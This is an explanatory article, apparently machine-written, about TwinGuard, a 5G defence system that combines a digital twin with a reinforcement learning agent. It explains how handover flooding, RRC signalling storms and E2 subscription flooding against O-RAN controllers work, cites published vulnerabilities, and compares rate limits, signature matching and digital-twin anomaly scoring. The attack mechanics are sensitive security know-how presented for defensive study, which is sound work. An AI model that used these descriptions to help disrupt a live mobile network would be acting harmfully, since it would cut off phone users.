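# TwinGuard: the University of Surrey's AI defence against 5G cyberattacks

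## What did the researchers announce, and what kind of network does it protect?

TwinGuard is a research system that detects and blocks attacks on 5G mobile networks. It combines a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network, kept in sync using live data) with a reinforcement learning agent (software that uses rewards and penalties to learn which actions to take). Its developers announced it on 10 March 2026 in the University of Surrey press release *AI-powered defence system stops 5G cyber-attacks in a fraction of a second*. They reported that it had detected and blocked attacks in two test networks in under 100 milliseconds.

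The attacks included a flood of fake handover signals and a flood of data requests from a malicious app. Both target the control plane, the signalling that sets up and manages connections, as distinct from the data users send. TwinGuard is not a product, and no operator runs it. The team's stated next step is to try it in larger networks with more cells. (Some unrelated email and web security systems also go by the name TwinGuard.)

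The work was four months old when the university publicised it. Gupta, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2025) first presented *TwinGuard*, a six-page paper, at TrustCom, an academic conference on trust and security in computing held in Guiyang, China, from 14 to 17 November 2025. The paper was then published in IEEE Xplore, the online library of the engineers' professional body IEEE, on 2 February 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI-powered defence system stops 5G cyber-attacks in a fraction of a second*, a longer version of the press release.

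Neha Gupta, the first author, designed the framework at Surrey's 5G/6G Innovation Centre, where her co-author Mohammad Shojafar also works. Sotiris Moschoyiannis, of the university's Centre for Cyber Security, led the study. Chuan Heng Foh, of the 6G Innovation Centre within Surrey's Institute for Communication Systems, also co-wrote *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of the data that open mobile networks produce. The other four authors are Liam O'Driscoll, Taneya Sharma, Ioana Boureanu and Helen Treharne. The citation at the foot of the longer release lists only six authors, omitting Treharne and Moschoyiannis, although the release describes Moschoyiannis as the study's leader.

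### How a phone connects

A mobile network consists of a radio access network (RAN) and a core. The RAN is the masts and computers that connect phones to the rest of the network. The core checks who a subscriber is, sets up their sessions and passes their traffic to and from the internet. For decades operators bought the RAN more or less as a sealed package. Broadband Breakfast's *8 Years After Its Founding at Mobile World Congress* (2026) recounts that a handful of vendors controlled the radios, the software and the interfaces between them, and an operator that had picked one vendor was stuck with it.

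O-RAN (Open Radio Access Network) is a design that splits the radio access network into parts from different vendors and joins them with standard interfaces. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry body founded in 2018, writes the specifications. A conventional base station does nearly all its processing in one box. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (Liang and Zhang, 2026) describes how three units share that work in an O-RAN network. The radio unit sits at the antenna and contains the amplifiers, the converters and a small share of the signal processing. The distributed unit does the fast work of scheduling when each phone transmits, correcting errors and arranging for lost data to be sent again. The central unit, often in a data centre and serving several distributed units, manages connections and encryption. Only the radio unit needs dedicated hardware. Everything else can run as software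 on ordinary servers, which is a large part of O-RAN's appeal.

Mayhoub and colleagues trace the messages exchanged when someone switches on a phone. The phone first transmits a short, predefined signal called a preamble. The radio unit picks it up, and the distributed unit answers with a grant, which is permission to transmit. The phone uses the grant to send a setup request, which the distributed unit forwards to the central unit. The central unit returns a setup message along the same path. The phone then confirms that setup is complete, and that confirmation can also carry its request to register with the core. The central unit passes the registration request to the core function responsible for access and mobility, and the core authenticates the subscriber and looks up which services the subscription allows.

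The phone and the network have now exchanged five messages over the air, all of them part of the control plane, and the phone's owner has not yet loaded a web page.

When the owner opens a page, the data takes a different route. The central unit has a control half and a user-data half. Packets from the phone travel through the radio unit and distributed unit to the user-data half, then through a tunnel to a separate part of the core, which forwards them to the internet. The tunnel carries identifiers that match each packet to its session.

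Because of this separation, an attacker can cut people off by overloading the control plane, without reading or altering anyone's traffic. A phone that cannot finish its setup exchange never gets a path for user data. Signalling continues after a phone connects. As the train pulls out, the phone reports how strongly it receives the surrounding cells, and the control half of the central unit uses those reports to order a handover, the transfer of the phone's connection from one cell to another. A train full of phones produces many legitimate handovers in a short time.

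### The controller and its apps

Besides splitting the base station into separate parts, O-RAN adds a platform that lets third-party software control the radio network while it runs.

Liang and Zhang give the example of a big sports event. A 4G operator who expected a crowd would typically reconfigure the nearby cells by hand beforehand, giving them more bandwidth or changing their power. In an O-RAN network, the near-real-time controller (called the near-RT RIC in the specifications) can make such changes as the crowd moves, for instance by adjusting the power of neighbouring cells or shifting users from a full cell to an emptier one. The logic for these changes is in xApps, applications that run on the controller and often come from third parties. There are xApps for balancing load, reducing interference, timing handovers and spotting anomalies.

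Engineers sort these functions by how long one control loop takes, from measurement to decision to command. The near-real-time controller handles loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time controller handles loops longer than 1 second, and its applications are called rApps. An rApp can use data from the whole network and months of history, so it suits long-range planning and training machine learning models. It sends guidance to the near-real-time controller over an interface called A1. This guidance limits what the xApps may choose to do, but the rApp does not command the radios itself.

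Neither controller is much use when a response is needed in under 10 milliseconds. *AI-Native Open RAN* (Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues, 2026) points out that just carrying the data to a central controller takes too long. Researchers have proposed another class of application, the dApp, which would run beside the distributed and central units. TwinGuard's headline figure of under 100 milliseconds falls within the near-real-time band, so a response at that speed is at least compatible with the loop in which xApps operate.

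An xApp sees and influences the radio network through the E2 interface, the link that carries measurements from base stations to the near-real-time controller and commands back. At the base station end, E2 connects to the distributed and central units. Mayhoub and colleagues set out the exchange, which goes roughly like this:

1. An xApp needs measurements, so the controller sends a subscription request to a unit of the base station. The request contains a trigger (a fixed interval, say, or a certain condition in the network) and a list of actions for the unit to perform whenever the trigger fires.
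2. If the unit accepts, it returns a subscription response.
3. From then on the unit sends a report each time the trigger fires. The reports contain aggregated telemetry, the measurements a network reports about its own state, such as a cell's throughput, the share of its radio capacity in use or the number of phones connected to it.
4. The xApp processes the reports. If its logic calls for a change, the controller sends a control request with the command inside.
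5. The unit carries out the command and acknowledges it, or else returns a failure message. The controller can also ask for no acknowledgement at all.

Two layers of standards govern these messages. The first defines the types of message and their order. The second, the service model, defines what the contents mean, so that "throughput" is the same quantity in every vendor's reports. Without the service model, an xApp could receive data from any vendor's base station but interpret almost none of it.

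A single subscription request can create a lot of work for the controller because it starts a stream of reports that continues until something stops it. In a hypothetical case, an xApp that subscribes to 50 units at an interval of 100 milliseconds brings in 500 reports a second, and ten such xApps bring in 5,000. This is legitimate use, and a busy network may well need it. But a malicious app can use the same procedure to overload the controller, which is the second of the attacks in the Surrey tests.

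E2 also lets the controller install a standing rule at the base station or query it once for specific information. In another service, the base station pauses a procedure partway through and waits for the controller's answer. This pause matters for security because an overloaded controller can then delay a phone's live connection.

The acknowledgement in step 5 also doesn't prove that the base station applied the change. In *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026), a control request on the testbed came back as successful although the base station had never applied the change. An automatic defence that relies on such acknowledgements could therefore wrongly log an attack as blocked, unless it checks the command's effect in later measurements.

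### Vendor choice and points of entry

An open network lets an operator buy radios from one firm and software from another, replace either separately, and make suppliers compete on price. It also lets small firms sell one good component without building an entire network.

The same design also creates security risks. Where two firms' products meet, there is now a documented interface, and someone has to authenticate both ends, encrypt the traffic and watch for misuse. The controller runs code from outsiders and gives that code some control over live radio equipment. Liang and Zhang, comparing the two architectures, judge that the traditional closed network has the smaller attack surface (fewer places for an intruder to get in), but its operator depends on the vendor for security. They rate the open network as more exposed but quicker to respond, since an operator can isolate or patch one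 component without overhauling the rest, and can install detection software from a specialist firm rather than wait for the vendor to supply it.

It is hard to say which effect is larger in general, and the answer probably varies with how well an operator runs its network. But it seems clear that TwinGuard depends on the second. An open interface exposes live measurements to malicious apps, but a university team needs those same measurements to build a defence. In a sealed network, the vendor would have to build it.

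Digital certificates, which network equipment uses to prove its identity, illustrate the change. In a single-vendor network, the equipment arrives with certificates the vendor has already signed, and the vendor's management software usually looks after them. The security work group of the O-RAN ALLIANCE notes that this is no longer enough when the parts come from several firms. The group has had to define how each component enrols, how it renews its certificate and how the network revokes a certificate that can no longer be trusted. It planned to spend part of 2026 refining the details with other groups.

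The group specifies IPsec, a standard method for encrypting and authenticating network traffic, on the E2 interface. Vendors must sign their applications, and the operator's management system must check the signature. These are sensible measures against an outsider who tries to break in on the link. They do much less against a validly signed xApp that the operator installed and that turns out to be hostile or to have an exploitable flaw, because it already has its credentials. In its previous annual update, the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) listed the near-real-time controller among the components for which the group had identified new threats during 2024.

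Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the xApp, the controller and the base station may come from three different companies. Zhang and colleagues observe that no single party can then vouch for a control action from end to end. The false success on their testbed is a small example, in which the message looked fine to the sender but the change never took place.

### Deployment in 2026

Fewer real networks look like this than one would expect from the volume of research, and the number depends a good deal on what is counted.

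The American operator AT&T is among the largest adopters. In December 2023 it signed a $14 billion deal with the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson and said it expected 70% of its mobile traffic to run over open platforms by late 2026, according to DCD's *AT&T lauds Open RAN progress, eyes further small cell opportunities* (2025). In March 2026 the company's vice president for RAN technology reported that the share had passed 50%. But that figure refers to "open-capable" hardware, which Soni (2026), in *AT&T Advances Open RAN Readiness*, defines as infrastructure designed to support open architectures over time. A mast can therefore count towards the total even if every component on it comes from one supplier.

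The part of AT&T's network that mixes vendors looked much smaller. Soni mentions a completed call on the commercial network using Ericsson processing equipment and radios from 1Finity, a Fujitsu subsidiary. According to Fierce Network's *AT&T marks latest open RAN achievement with Ericsson, 1Finity*, the call took place in Texas, when AT&T had moved nearly 40% of its gear from Nokia to Ericsson. By March, the radio replacement was more than half complete, and the cloud software version of the RAN was live in two cities. This is progress, though much of it so far has been replacing one big supplier with another.

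In *Open RAN Operator Survey*, Brown (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia, asked 88 people who work for mobile operators how far multi-vendor open RAN had entered their company's planning. Thirteen per cent said that their company was actively deploying the O-RAN architecture and interfaces in its production network. Another 27% said that O-RAN principles were guiding their future plans, and Brown counts both groups as meaningful adopters, for a total of 40%. That seems generous, because the second group described plans rather than deployment, and Brown himself says that large networks built purely from several vendors' parts are still uncommon. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, since 40% of respondents were in the United States or Canada and staff of the larger North American operators were keener than the rest. Two firms with a commercial interest in the results, 1Finity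 and Qualcomm, sponsored the survey and helped to write the questionnaire.

GSMA Intelligence's *Open RAN as 2026 looms* (2025) is more pessimistic. GSMA Intelligence is the research arm of the operators' trade body, so it has less reason to overstate the market's prospects. It found that 22% of operators were in the initial phases of deploying open RAN, compared with 21% in 2019 for a slightly broader category that included other open networking technologies. Open RAN's standing as a technology priority was close to its lowest ever. The analysts also recall a series of ambitious forecasts that did not come true. That is a reason for caution about the projection of about 1.3 million open RAN base stations by the end of the decade, which Liang and Zhang repeat from the trade association 5G Americas.

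The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which promotes the standard, says in *Multiple operators are “getting their hands dirty” deploying O-RAN-based networks!* (2026) that large-scale deployments are under way. It also acknowledges that the transition has taken longer than many expected, and that operators often begin with only a few vendors and add others gradually.

The most important figure for TwinGuard is the number of live networks that run third-party xApps on a near-real-time controller. None of the figures above measures this, but indirect evidence suggests the number is low. The third-party application that AT&T runs in its live network is an rApp, which runs on the slower controller, and Soni describes AT&T as the first operator in the world to have done even this. The O-RAN ALLIANCE also expects that automation built on rApps may become the most influential part of O-RAN. Its *O-RAN specifications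 have matured significantly* (2026) still lists the programming interfaces between the controllers and third-party apps as work for 2026.

A hostile xApp that floods a near-real-time controller does not yet threaten most phone users, because their operators have not built the kind of network it would attack. That is a decent reason to work on the defence early, while the specifications can still change. The handover flood is a less remote danger, because every mobile network has to move phones from cell to cell, whether or not its interfaces are open.

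## How do the two attacks work, and how else can they be stopped?

A mobile network does much of the work of a handover before it can tell whether the handover will succeed. Handover flooding exploits this by making the network start large numbers of useless handovers.

### What a handover costs

*Precheck Sequence Based False Base Station Detection During Handover* (2023) divides the procedure into preparation, execution and completion. Between two base stations it typically goes like this:

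1. In preparation, the phone reports that a neighbouring cell is stronger than its own. The base station serving the phone (the source) asks the neighbour (the target) to take over. The target checks that it has room, reserves capacity and an identifier for the phone, and accepts.
2. In execution, the source orders the phone to move. The phone leaves the source, sends a preamble to the target and receives permission to transmit.
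3. In completion, the phone confirms that it has arrived. The target gets the core to redirect the phone's data, and the source deletes its record of the phone.

A handover takes roughly ten messages for one phone, and for a short time both cells hold memory and radio capacity for it. If the phone never arrives, the target cell keeps its reservation until a timer runs out. O-RAN adds more messages because the central and distributed units must also communicate with each other. An xApp can add still more if it has told the base station to pause each handover and wait for guidance, an option that *Managing O-RAN Networks* (2024) describes. A flood of handovers then also floods the controller with queries.

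The University of Surrey describes its handover attack as using fake signals to try to overwhelm the system that manages connections between masts. Other researchers have found several ways to produce such signals, and the Surrey team may have used a different one.

The measurement report is a weak point because, according to *You have been warned* (2022), a study of attacks on 5G emergency alerts, the radio network doesn't verify it before carrying out a handover. Even a legitimate phone can send a misleading report. *Bridging the Security Gap* (2025) describes an attack in which a transmitter imitates a base station and a nearby phone reports it as a strong neighbour. The phone's connection is encrypted, but that doesn't help because the phone itself has measured a fake signal. The source base station starts a handover, the phone detaches, and its attempts to join the imitation cell can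 fail repeatedly. A phone whose handover fails will then ask to re-establish its old connection or set up a new one, so each fake handover can also make the network handle a connection setup.

This attacker needs a transmitter within range of the victims but no account with the operator. *RadioShield* (Abed Zadeh, Siniarski and colleagues, 2026) considers two other attackers. One controls a botnet of compromised phones with valid credentials. The other has enough influence over the network's infrastructure to take a distributed unit out of service, which forces all the phones connected to it to connect elsewhere at once. None of the three has to get an app onto the controller.

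Much of the published measurement concerns RRC signalling storms, which are closely related to handover flooding. RRC is the protocol that manages radio connections. In a signalling storm, a phone keeps requesting a new connection but never completes the setup, and the base station reserves a place for every unfinished request. In *RRC Signaling Storm Detection in O-RAN*, Nguyen, El Malki and Rebecchi (2025), three researchers at Ericsson, tested a software base station that had 16 places and held each unfinished request for 2.7 seconds. The time it takes to fill up is the number of free places divided by the attack rate, which gives 0.12 seconds at 132 requests a second. The team measured 0.146 seconds. After that, the attacker retook places as soon as the timer released them, and the base station was unavailable about 95% of the time.

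Sixteen places is very few, so these times don't carry over directly to a commercial base station. Adding places delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. When Giustini, Lacava and colleagues (2026) raised the limit in steps from 16 to 64 in *StormShield*, the time to exhaustion grew in proportion.

### What a subscription costs

E2 subscription flooding needs no radio equipment. The attacker needs an xApp that is already running on the near-real-time controller.

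The O-RAN Software Community, a joint project of the O-RAN ALLIANCE and the Linux Foundation, publishes an open-source version of this controller. In *Covert Communication Channels in the O-RAN SC Near-Real Time RIC*, Balint, Thimmaraju and Schmid (2026) trace what happens when an xApp asks the controller for data. A component called the Subscription Manager acknowledges the request immediately, before processing it. The Routing Manager then sets up a route for the resulting messages. The request goes to the base station through the E2 termination, the controller's end of the link. When the base station answers, or fails to answer in time, the Subscription Manager notifies the xApp of the outcome. It also keeps a record of the subscription until the xApp cancels it.

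So one short message takes up memory and creates work for three parts of the controller and for the base station, even before any reports arrive. A normal xApp might send a few of these messages when it starts up and then just receive data, but a hostile one can keep sending them.

It can do so because it shares the platform with other xApps. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) summarises earlier work in which a malicious xApp continuously sent subscription messages and kept legitimate xApps from subscribing. The controller is designed to serve such requests, so it has no reason to refuse any one of them.

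Either an insider or an outsider could put such an app in place, according to *Endless Subscriptions* (Klement, Brighente and colleagues, 2025), the main study of this attack. An insider could be a company that writes xApps for the operator, or a second operator that shares the same radio equipment. An outsider would have to gain control of an xApp by other means. The team also points out that no security measure checks whether a new xApp is malicious, so the controller's owner can't tell at installation.

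### How quickly must a defence respond?

An invented example shows why the speed of the response can matter. Suppose a controller serves 200 subscription requests a second and has room for another 100 in its queue. If 1,200 arrive each second, the queue grows by 1,000 a second and is full after 0.1 seconds. In general:

time to fill = room in the queue ÷ (arrival rate − service rate)

A defence that blocks the flood after 50 milliseconds leaves 50 requests waiting, and the controller can clear them in a quarter of a second. If the defence takes a full second, the controller has by then turned away about 900 requests, some of them from legitimate xApps. Any request that got into the full queue waited half a second, which is a long time on a platform whose control loops should finish within one second.

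TwinGuard's figure of under 100 milliseconds is about right for a flood of this size, with little margin. If 2,200 requests arrived each second, the queue would fill in 50 milliseconds.

Now suppose only 210 requests arrive each second. The queue takes 10 seconds to fill, so it hardly matters whether the defence acts in 0.1 seconds or 2. The hard part is recognising an attack when traffic is only 5% above what the controller can handle.

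A patient attacker can succeed without filling the queue. An xApp could open one subscription a second, ask for ten reports a second on each, and never cancel any. After ten minutes it would have 600 subscriptions and the controller would be receiving 6,000 reports a second, even though the request queue had stayed almost empty. Signalling storms can also be slow. The Ericsson team's base station held each unfinished request for 2.7 seconds, so an attacker could have kept all 16 places occupied with far fewer than 132 requests a second.

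The Surrey announcement mentions attackers who escalate slowly or imitate normal traffic. A response time of 100 milliseconds matters least against these attackers.

### Tests on real controller software

Klement and colleagues flooded two controllers, the O-RAN Software Community's and FlexRIC, an open-source alternative popular with researchers. Seven of the eight open-source O-RAN platforms the team identified include one or the other. Both controllers were vulnerable, and the team traced the weakness to a lack of rate limiting, meaning nothing capped how many requests an app could send. The team's disclosures led to three entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

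The catalogue lists several such flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-34034* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that crashes FlexRIC when it receives a high number of subscription requests, and rates it medium in severity. NVD's *CVE-2024-34035*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flood from an xApp that crashes the O-RAN Software Community controller's E2 manager, which manages the controller's connections to base stations. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-34036* (2025) reports that a flood could disrupt a base station's first attempt to connect to a later release of the same controller.

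The damage can also spread beyond the controller. In *VOTA*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) ran a malicious xApp on FlexRIC against a real radio in their laboratory. The base station software ran out of resources and crashed, and the connected phone's data rates collapsed. However, the controller and the base station shared one software container on one workstation, so nothing between them slowed the flood. An operator's equipment would probably be further apart and better protected.

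Balint and colleagues studied whether two xApps that the operator had deliberately isolated from each other could still exchange data. They were not studying floods, but in 2026 they found two flaws in the Subscription Manager that make this exchange possible. The first is that the Subscription Manager doesn't check that the return address in a request belongs to the xApp that sent it, so an xApp can have a notification containing a little data delivered to another xApp. This carried about 17 bytes a second. The second involves a debugging page that lists the return addresses of subscriptions. One xApp can write data into the address field and another can read it on the page, at about 68 kilobytes a second.

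These are leaks, but the measurements also help explain overload. Ten small requests a second was the fastest rate that caused no noticeable slowdown, and even then each run took longer than the last until the team reinstalled the controller. Fewer than five very large messages a second brought the whole installation down beyond recovery. The controller ran in a virtual machine on a consumer laptop, so an operator's servers would surely cope with more. Still, the load a request creates clearly depends on its contents, which a defence that only counts requests doesn't take into account.

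The Subscription Manager has had at least one other serious flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57446* (2025) describes how a remote attacker can use a crafted request to exhaust the resources of the release that Balint and colleagues tested. INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as high, at 7.5 out of 10.

### Authentication, access rights and signatures

The simplest precaution is to check which xApp is sending a request and what it is allowed to do. *Securing 5G OpenRAN with a Scalable Authorization Framework for xApps* (2022) explains that, without these checks, a malicious xApp could read information meant for other apps, or pose as one of them to send commands to the radio equipment.

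Balint and colleagues recommend several fixes, some of which the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group had already proposed. Both ends of the subscription interface should authenticate each other, each xApp should have explicit permission for the functions it uses, and the Subscription Manager should check return addresses. An operator could also give xApps separate controllers, so that a flood from one app would not exhaust a Subscription Manager that the others need. This would isolate the apps strongly but require more controllers.

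Access rights alone won't stop a flood from an xApp that has permission to subscribe. But they make other defences possible, such as a limit on each app, which would be of little use if one app could pose as several.

Signature matching compares messages with known malicious patterns. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) built a version for E2 messages in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*. Several of them work at Surrey, including TwinGuard's co-author Mohammad Shojafar. Their framework also includes a learned detector for false telemetry and requires each xApp to produce a hash (a short fingerprint of its code) that matches a trusted register. The whole framework added less than 80 milliseconds of delay in a test network with 500 phones.

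The hash check should catch an xApp that someone altered after the operator registered it, but not one that was already hostile, since its fingerprint will match. The message inspector examines traffic arriving from base stations, so it would miss a subscription flood, which starts among the xApps.

Signatures are more useful against malformed messages than against a flood of valid requests, in which no individual message looks wrong. Giustini and colleagues cite earlier work in which malformed subscription requests crashed the controller's E2 termination. In principle a single bad message could be enough, so a rate limit would not help, but a rule that rejects the pattern would work every time.

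### Detecting signalling storms

A detector for signalling storms has to distinguish an attack from a crowd, because both produce a surge of connection requests. Nguyen and colleagues do this using the number of setup requests that arrive and two ratios, one comparing completed setups with requests and the other comparing completed setups with the base station's replies.

The second ratio is the main way to tell an attack from a crowd. In a crowd, an overloaded base station can't answer every phone, but the phones it answers finish their setup, whereas an attacker ignores the answers. The detector, an xApp, raises an alarm when requests surge and both ratios fall below 0.5. In 20 simulated attacks, it raised the alarm after about 90 milliseconds on average, roughly 60 milliseconds before the base station filled up. It also correctly recognised a simulated crowd. It doesn't block attacks,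 so some other mechanism would have to do that in the remaining 60 milliseconds.

Blocking is difficult because a phone that never completes setup is never authenticated, and its temporary identifier changes with every attempt. In StormShield, Giustini and colleagues instead group requests by signal strength and timing advance, a correction that depends on the phone's distance from the mast. Many unfinished requests with nearly the same values probably come from one device, so the system blocks new requests that match. The block expires after a while so that it doesn't shut out a legitimate phone indefinitely.

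The team tested StormShield with real radios, including a commercial radio unit. It blocked attackers within 106.5 milliseconds on average, with 97.6% accuracy. With one attacker, it took 91 milliseconds to detect and block the attack, which would otherwise have filled up the base station in 326 milliseconds. In 17% to 25% of the runs with a stationary victim, the system also blocked the one legitimate phone trying to connect. Each scenario had only 12 runs, so this means two or three failures per scenario, but that is a high rate for a defence meant to keep people connected.

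StormShield's accuracy also depended heavily on its thresholds. The researchers set it to treat more than three requests in 100 milliseconds as suspicious. When they raised that number to ten, the system missed 71% of attacks. When they lowered it to one and relaxed the test for unfinished setups, it raised a false alarm in every run without an attack.

*RAID* (2025) notes that an attacker can make a storm harder to detect by spreading requests over many distributed units. Each unit then receives traffic that looks harmless, and the storm forms only where the traffic combines at the central unit. The paper argues that detectors should not rely on temporary identifiers or on anything an attacker can alter. An attacker can alter signal strength by changing a phone's transmission power. *Experimental Validation and Mitigation of RRC Storm Attacks in 5G Cellular Networks* (2026) takes a lighter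 approach and looks for patterns of incomplete connections without fully identifying users.

Abed Zadeh and colleagues designed RadioShield to detect attacks closer to the radio, using a dApp on the distributed unit and an xApp as a second check. They built a physical testbed with two radio units and commercial 5G modems, and ran two kinds of storm for 30 minutes each. In the reboot storm, three modems disconnected and reconnected every few seconds. In the handover storm, the researchers switched one distributed unit off and on every minute or two, which forced its connected modems to move to the other one.

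The team then trained six machine learning models on radio measurements such as signal quality, error rates and throughput. The best model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. It distinguished attacks from normal traffic with 99.4% accuracy and was just as good at telling the two storms apart. A version trained on network traffic from above the radio layer still detected attacks with 97.9% accuracy, but it could barely distinguish a reboot storm from a handover storm. This favours using radio data, because an operator would want to respond differently to the two storms.

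The speed claim is weaker. The researchers report microsecond-scale inference, and *Demo* (2026), a companion paper, reports 0.13 milliseconds. That is how long the model takes to classify one set of measurements. Each set summarised a full second of radio activity, so a detector using the same data could wait up to a second for its input. StormShield's 106.5 milliseconds includes both detection and blocking, so the two figures are not comparable.

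In the StormShield and Ericsson results, both xApps usually raised the alarm before the base station was full. This counts against another argument by Abed Zadeh and colleagues, that xApp detectors react only after a storm has saturated the network. RadioShield doesn't yet block attacks, but the team is working on it.

### Would a simple rate limit be enough?

Stopping subscription flooding doesn't seem to require a security system that learns patterns of behaviour, though the Surrey researchers say future mobile networks will need such systems rather than ones that rely on fixed warning signs.

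A fixed limit works well against this attack because the controller can identify which xApp is sending each request, and most xApps have little reason to send hundreds a second. Klement and colleagues added a simple rate limit to FlexRIC and showed that it worked. In the invented example, a cap of 20 requests a second per xApp would hold the attacker to a tenth of the controller's capacity, so the queue wouldn't start to fill unless other traffic was already heavy.

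The limit would fail in some cases. Ten hostile xApps, or one that can pose as ten, could use up the whole capacity without exceeding it. A few requests that each use a lot of resources could do as much damage as many smaller ones. The xApp that opens one subscription a second would also stay within the limit. A strict limit could also hurt legitimate apps. Balint and colleagues note that some radio control functions depend on a steady stream of subscription requests. Many xApps may also need to resubscribe at once after a controller restarts.

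Fixed rules can also close most of these gaps. An operator can authenticate xApps, cap the number of subscriptions each may hold, limit message size, and charge each app for the volume of reports it requests. Choosing sensible numbers and revising them as the network changes is a real burden, but researchers should still show that a learning system does better than these rules, not just better than no defence.

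The Surrey claim is more convincing for handover flooding. A full train would trigger a limit on handovers per cell, which would then cut off the passengers and cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A limit per phone is more promising. A phone has normally authenticated before a handover, so the network can count its handovers, which could stop a few compromised phones that switch repeatedly between cells. A per-phone limit would do little against a large botnet, or against a false cell that causes one or two failed handovers for each of hundreds of uncompromised phones.

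A fixed ratio might still help with the false cell. By analogy with the Ericsson detector, the network could compare the number of handovers completed with the number started. Handovers on a train mostly succeed, while those towards a false cell mostly fail. This rule would miss compromised phones that complete every handover, and a detector that learns from many measurements at once could have an advantage against them.

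A model would need training examples that separate malicious handovers from legitimate ones. RadioShield's threat model puts mass handovers from high-speed trains in the same category as malicious handover storms, because both can overload the network. A model trained on those labels can recognise a mass handover, but it cannot learn from them which ones an operator should block.

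## What does a digital twin add to attack detection?

A detector that only counts handovers can't distinguish a train full of phones from a flooding attack. A digital twin predicts how many handovers this network should be producing right now, so the detector can compare the count with that prediction.

Without live data to keep it in step with the network, a digital twin would be an ordinary simulator. An engineer can learn a good deal about a planned network by giving a simulator a map of the masts and a guess at the traffic, but the output doesn't reflect what the real network is doing at the moment. Kundu, Lin and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Digital Twin RAN*, a report for the O-RAN ALLIANCE's research group, but many people use the term more loosely. Aijaz, Gufran and colleagues (2023), in *Open RAN for 5G Supply Chain Diversification*, complain that a "twin" is often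 just an external simulator with a weak link to the network, which makes it slow to give useful guidance.

An ordinary anomaly detector uses live data but has no model of how the network works. It learns from past measurements what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs, which can fail in an unfamiliar network. *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity* (Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil, 2026) compared ten learned models with a simpler statistical method for detecting jamming, which is interference that drowns out a radio signal. The test used about 25 hours of logs from eight 5G environments. In environments outside their training data, the learned models tended to miss jamming, while the statistical method still caught it but raised false alarms. A twin might avoid both problems because it calculates what this particular network should be doing, but only if the copy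 is accurate.

### From telemetry to a score

*Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (Liu, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle of measurement, prediction and action. This is the general method, and TwinGuard's own design may differ.

1. Telemetry arrives from the base stations. Reports come at different times and in different units, so software first aligns them to a common clock.
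2. The twin updates its state, such as the number of phones on each cell and the length of each queue.
3. The twin runs its model forward to predict the next measurements.
4. When the next report arrives, software subtracts the prediction from the observation. Engineers call the difference a residual.
5. Software scores the residual against the size of the errors the twin normally makes. A high score may mean an attack. It may also mean that the model is wrong and needs correcting.

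The model can be very simple. The tutorial uses this one for data waiting at a base station:

next queue = (current queue − amount served, or zero if that is negative) + new arrivals

The same formula works for subscription requests at the controller. Suppose 20 requests are waiting, the controller clears 10 every 50 milliseconds, and legitimate xApps send 10 in the same time. The model predicts the queue will still hold 20. If the next measurement is 70, the other 50 came from a source the model doesn't include.

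### A stadium empties

In another example with invented numbers, the twin predicts 40 handovers a second for a group of cells on an ordinary evening, and its past errors have a standard deviation of 8. The network reports 75.

gap = (observed − predicted) ÷ standard deviation = (75 − 40) ÷ 8 = 4.4

If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 readings. But suppose a football match has just finished nearby and the twin has data showing that the stadium is emptying. It now predicts 70 handovers a second, and the gap is (75 − 70) ÷ 8, or 0.6, which is not unusual.

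A fixed threshold can't classify both evenings correctly. A limit of 60 raises an alarm on both, while a limit of 80 raises none. A fixed threshold also misses even large floods at quiet times, because they stay below it.

| Situation | Predicted | Standard deviation | Observed | Gap | Twin, alarm above 3 | Fixed limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood on an ordinary evening | 40 | 8 | 75 | 4.4 | Alarm | Alarm |
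| Stadium emptying, no attack | 70 | 8 | 75 | 0.6 | No alarm | False alarm |
| Flood at 3 a.m. | 5 | 2 | 30 | 12.5 | Alarm | Missed |

The improvement comes from the information about the stadium, which has to come from a source other than the handover count, such as the match schedule or the number of phones connected to the cells inside the ground. A simpler detector with the same information and a table of typical match nights would probably do almost as well here. The twin should be more useful when the operator has no past example to put in the table, as with the first concert at a new venue.

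Attacks are also harder to detect in a crowd, because crowds are harder to predict. A realistic twin would use a larger standard deviation on match nights, perhaps 16. Adding 35 fake handovers a second to the predicted 70 would then produce a gap of only 2.2 standard deviations, although the same 35 stood out clearly on the ordinary evening. Predicting completed handovers as well as attempts would help if most of the fake ones fail.

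### Checking hundreds of times a second

A gap of more than 3 occurs by chance about once in 740 readings. A twin that updates every 5 milliseconds makes 200 comparisons a second, so if the errors were independent, this detector would raise a false alarm on each measurement roughly every four seconds.

The usual solution is to accumulate evidence. Zhang and colleagues do this in OpenTwin to detect when the twin no longer matches the network. They keep a running score that starts at 1. Each new gap multiplies the score by a factor, above 1 for a large gap and below 1 for an ordinary one, and the system acts when the score passes a limit such as 1,000. In a simplified version, the factor is e^(gap − 0.5). Starting from 1, a single gap of 3 raises the score to about 12, while three in a row raise it to about 1,800, which passes the limit. In tests on 5,000 measurements with no real change, the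 full method raised a false alarm in at most 2.3% of runs, compared with 51% for a standard test applied at every step.

The method in *Digital-Twin-Referenced Belief-Guided Q-Learning for Jammer Identification and Beam-Power Control* (Geranmayeh and Günlü, 2026) accumulates evidence because ordinary fading and noise can look like an attack. In simulations, it always identified a single jammer and found about 80% of the jammers when there were two. However, the researchers specified in advance that an attack was under way and how many jammers there were, so the results don't show that the method could detect an attack.

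Waiting for three reports to gather more evidence takes 15 milliseconds if they arrive every 5 milliseconds, but three seconds if they arrive once a second. A defence can therefore respond within 100 milliseconds only if reports are frequent or the attack is large enough to detect from one report.

### Tests against simpler detectors

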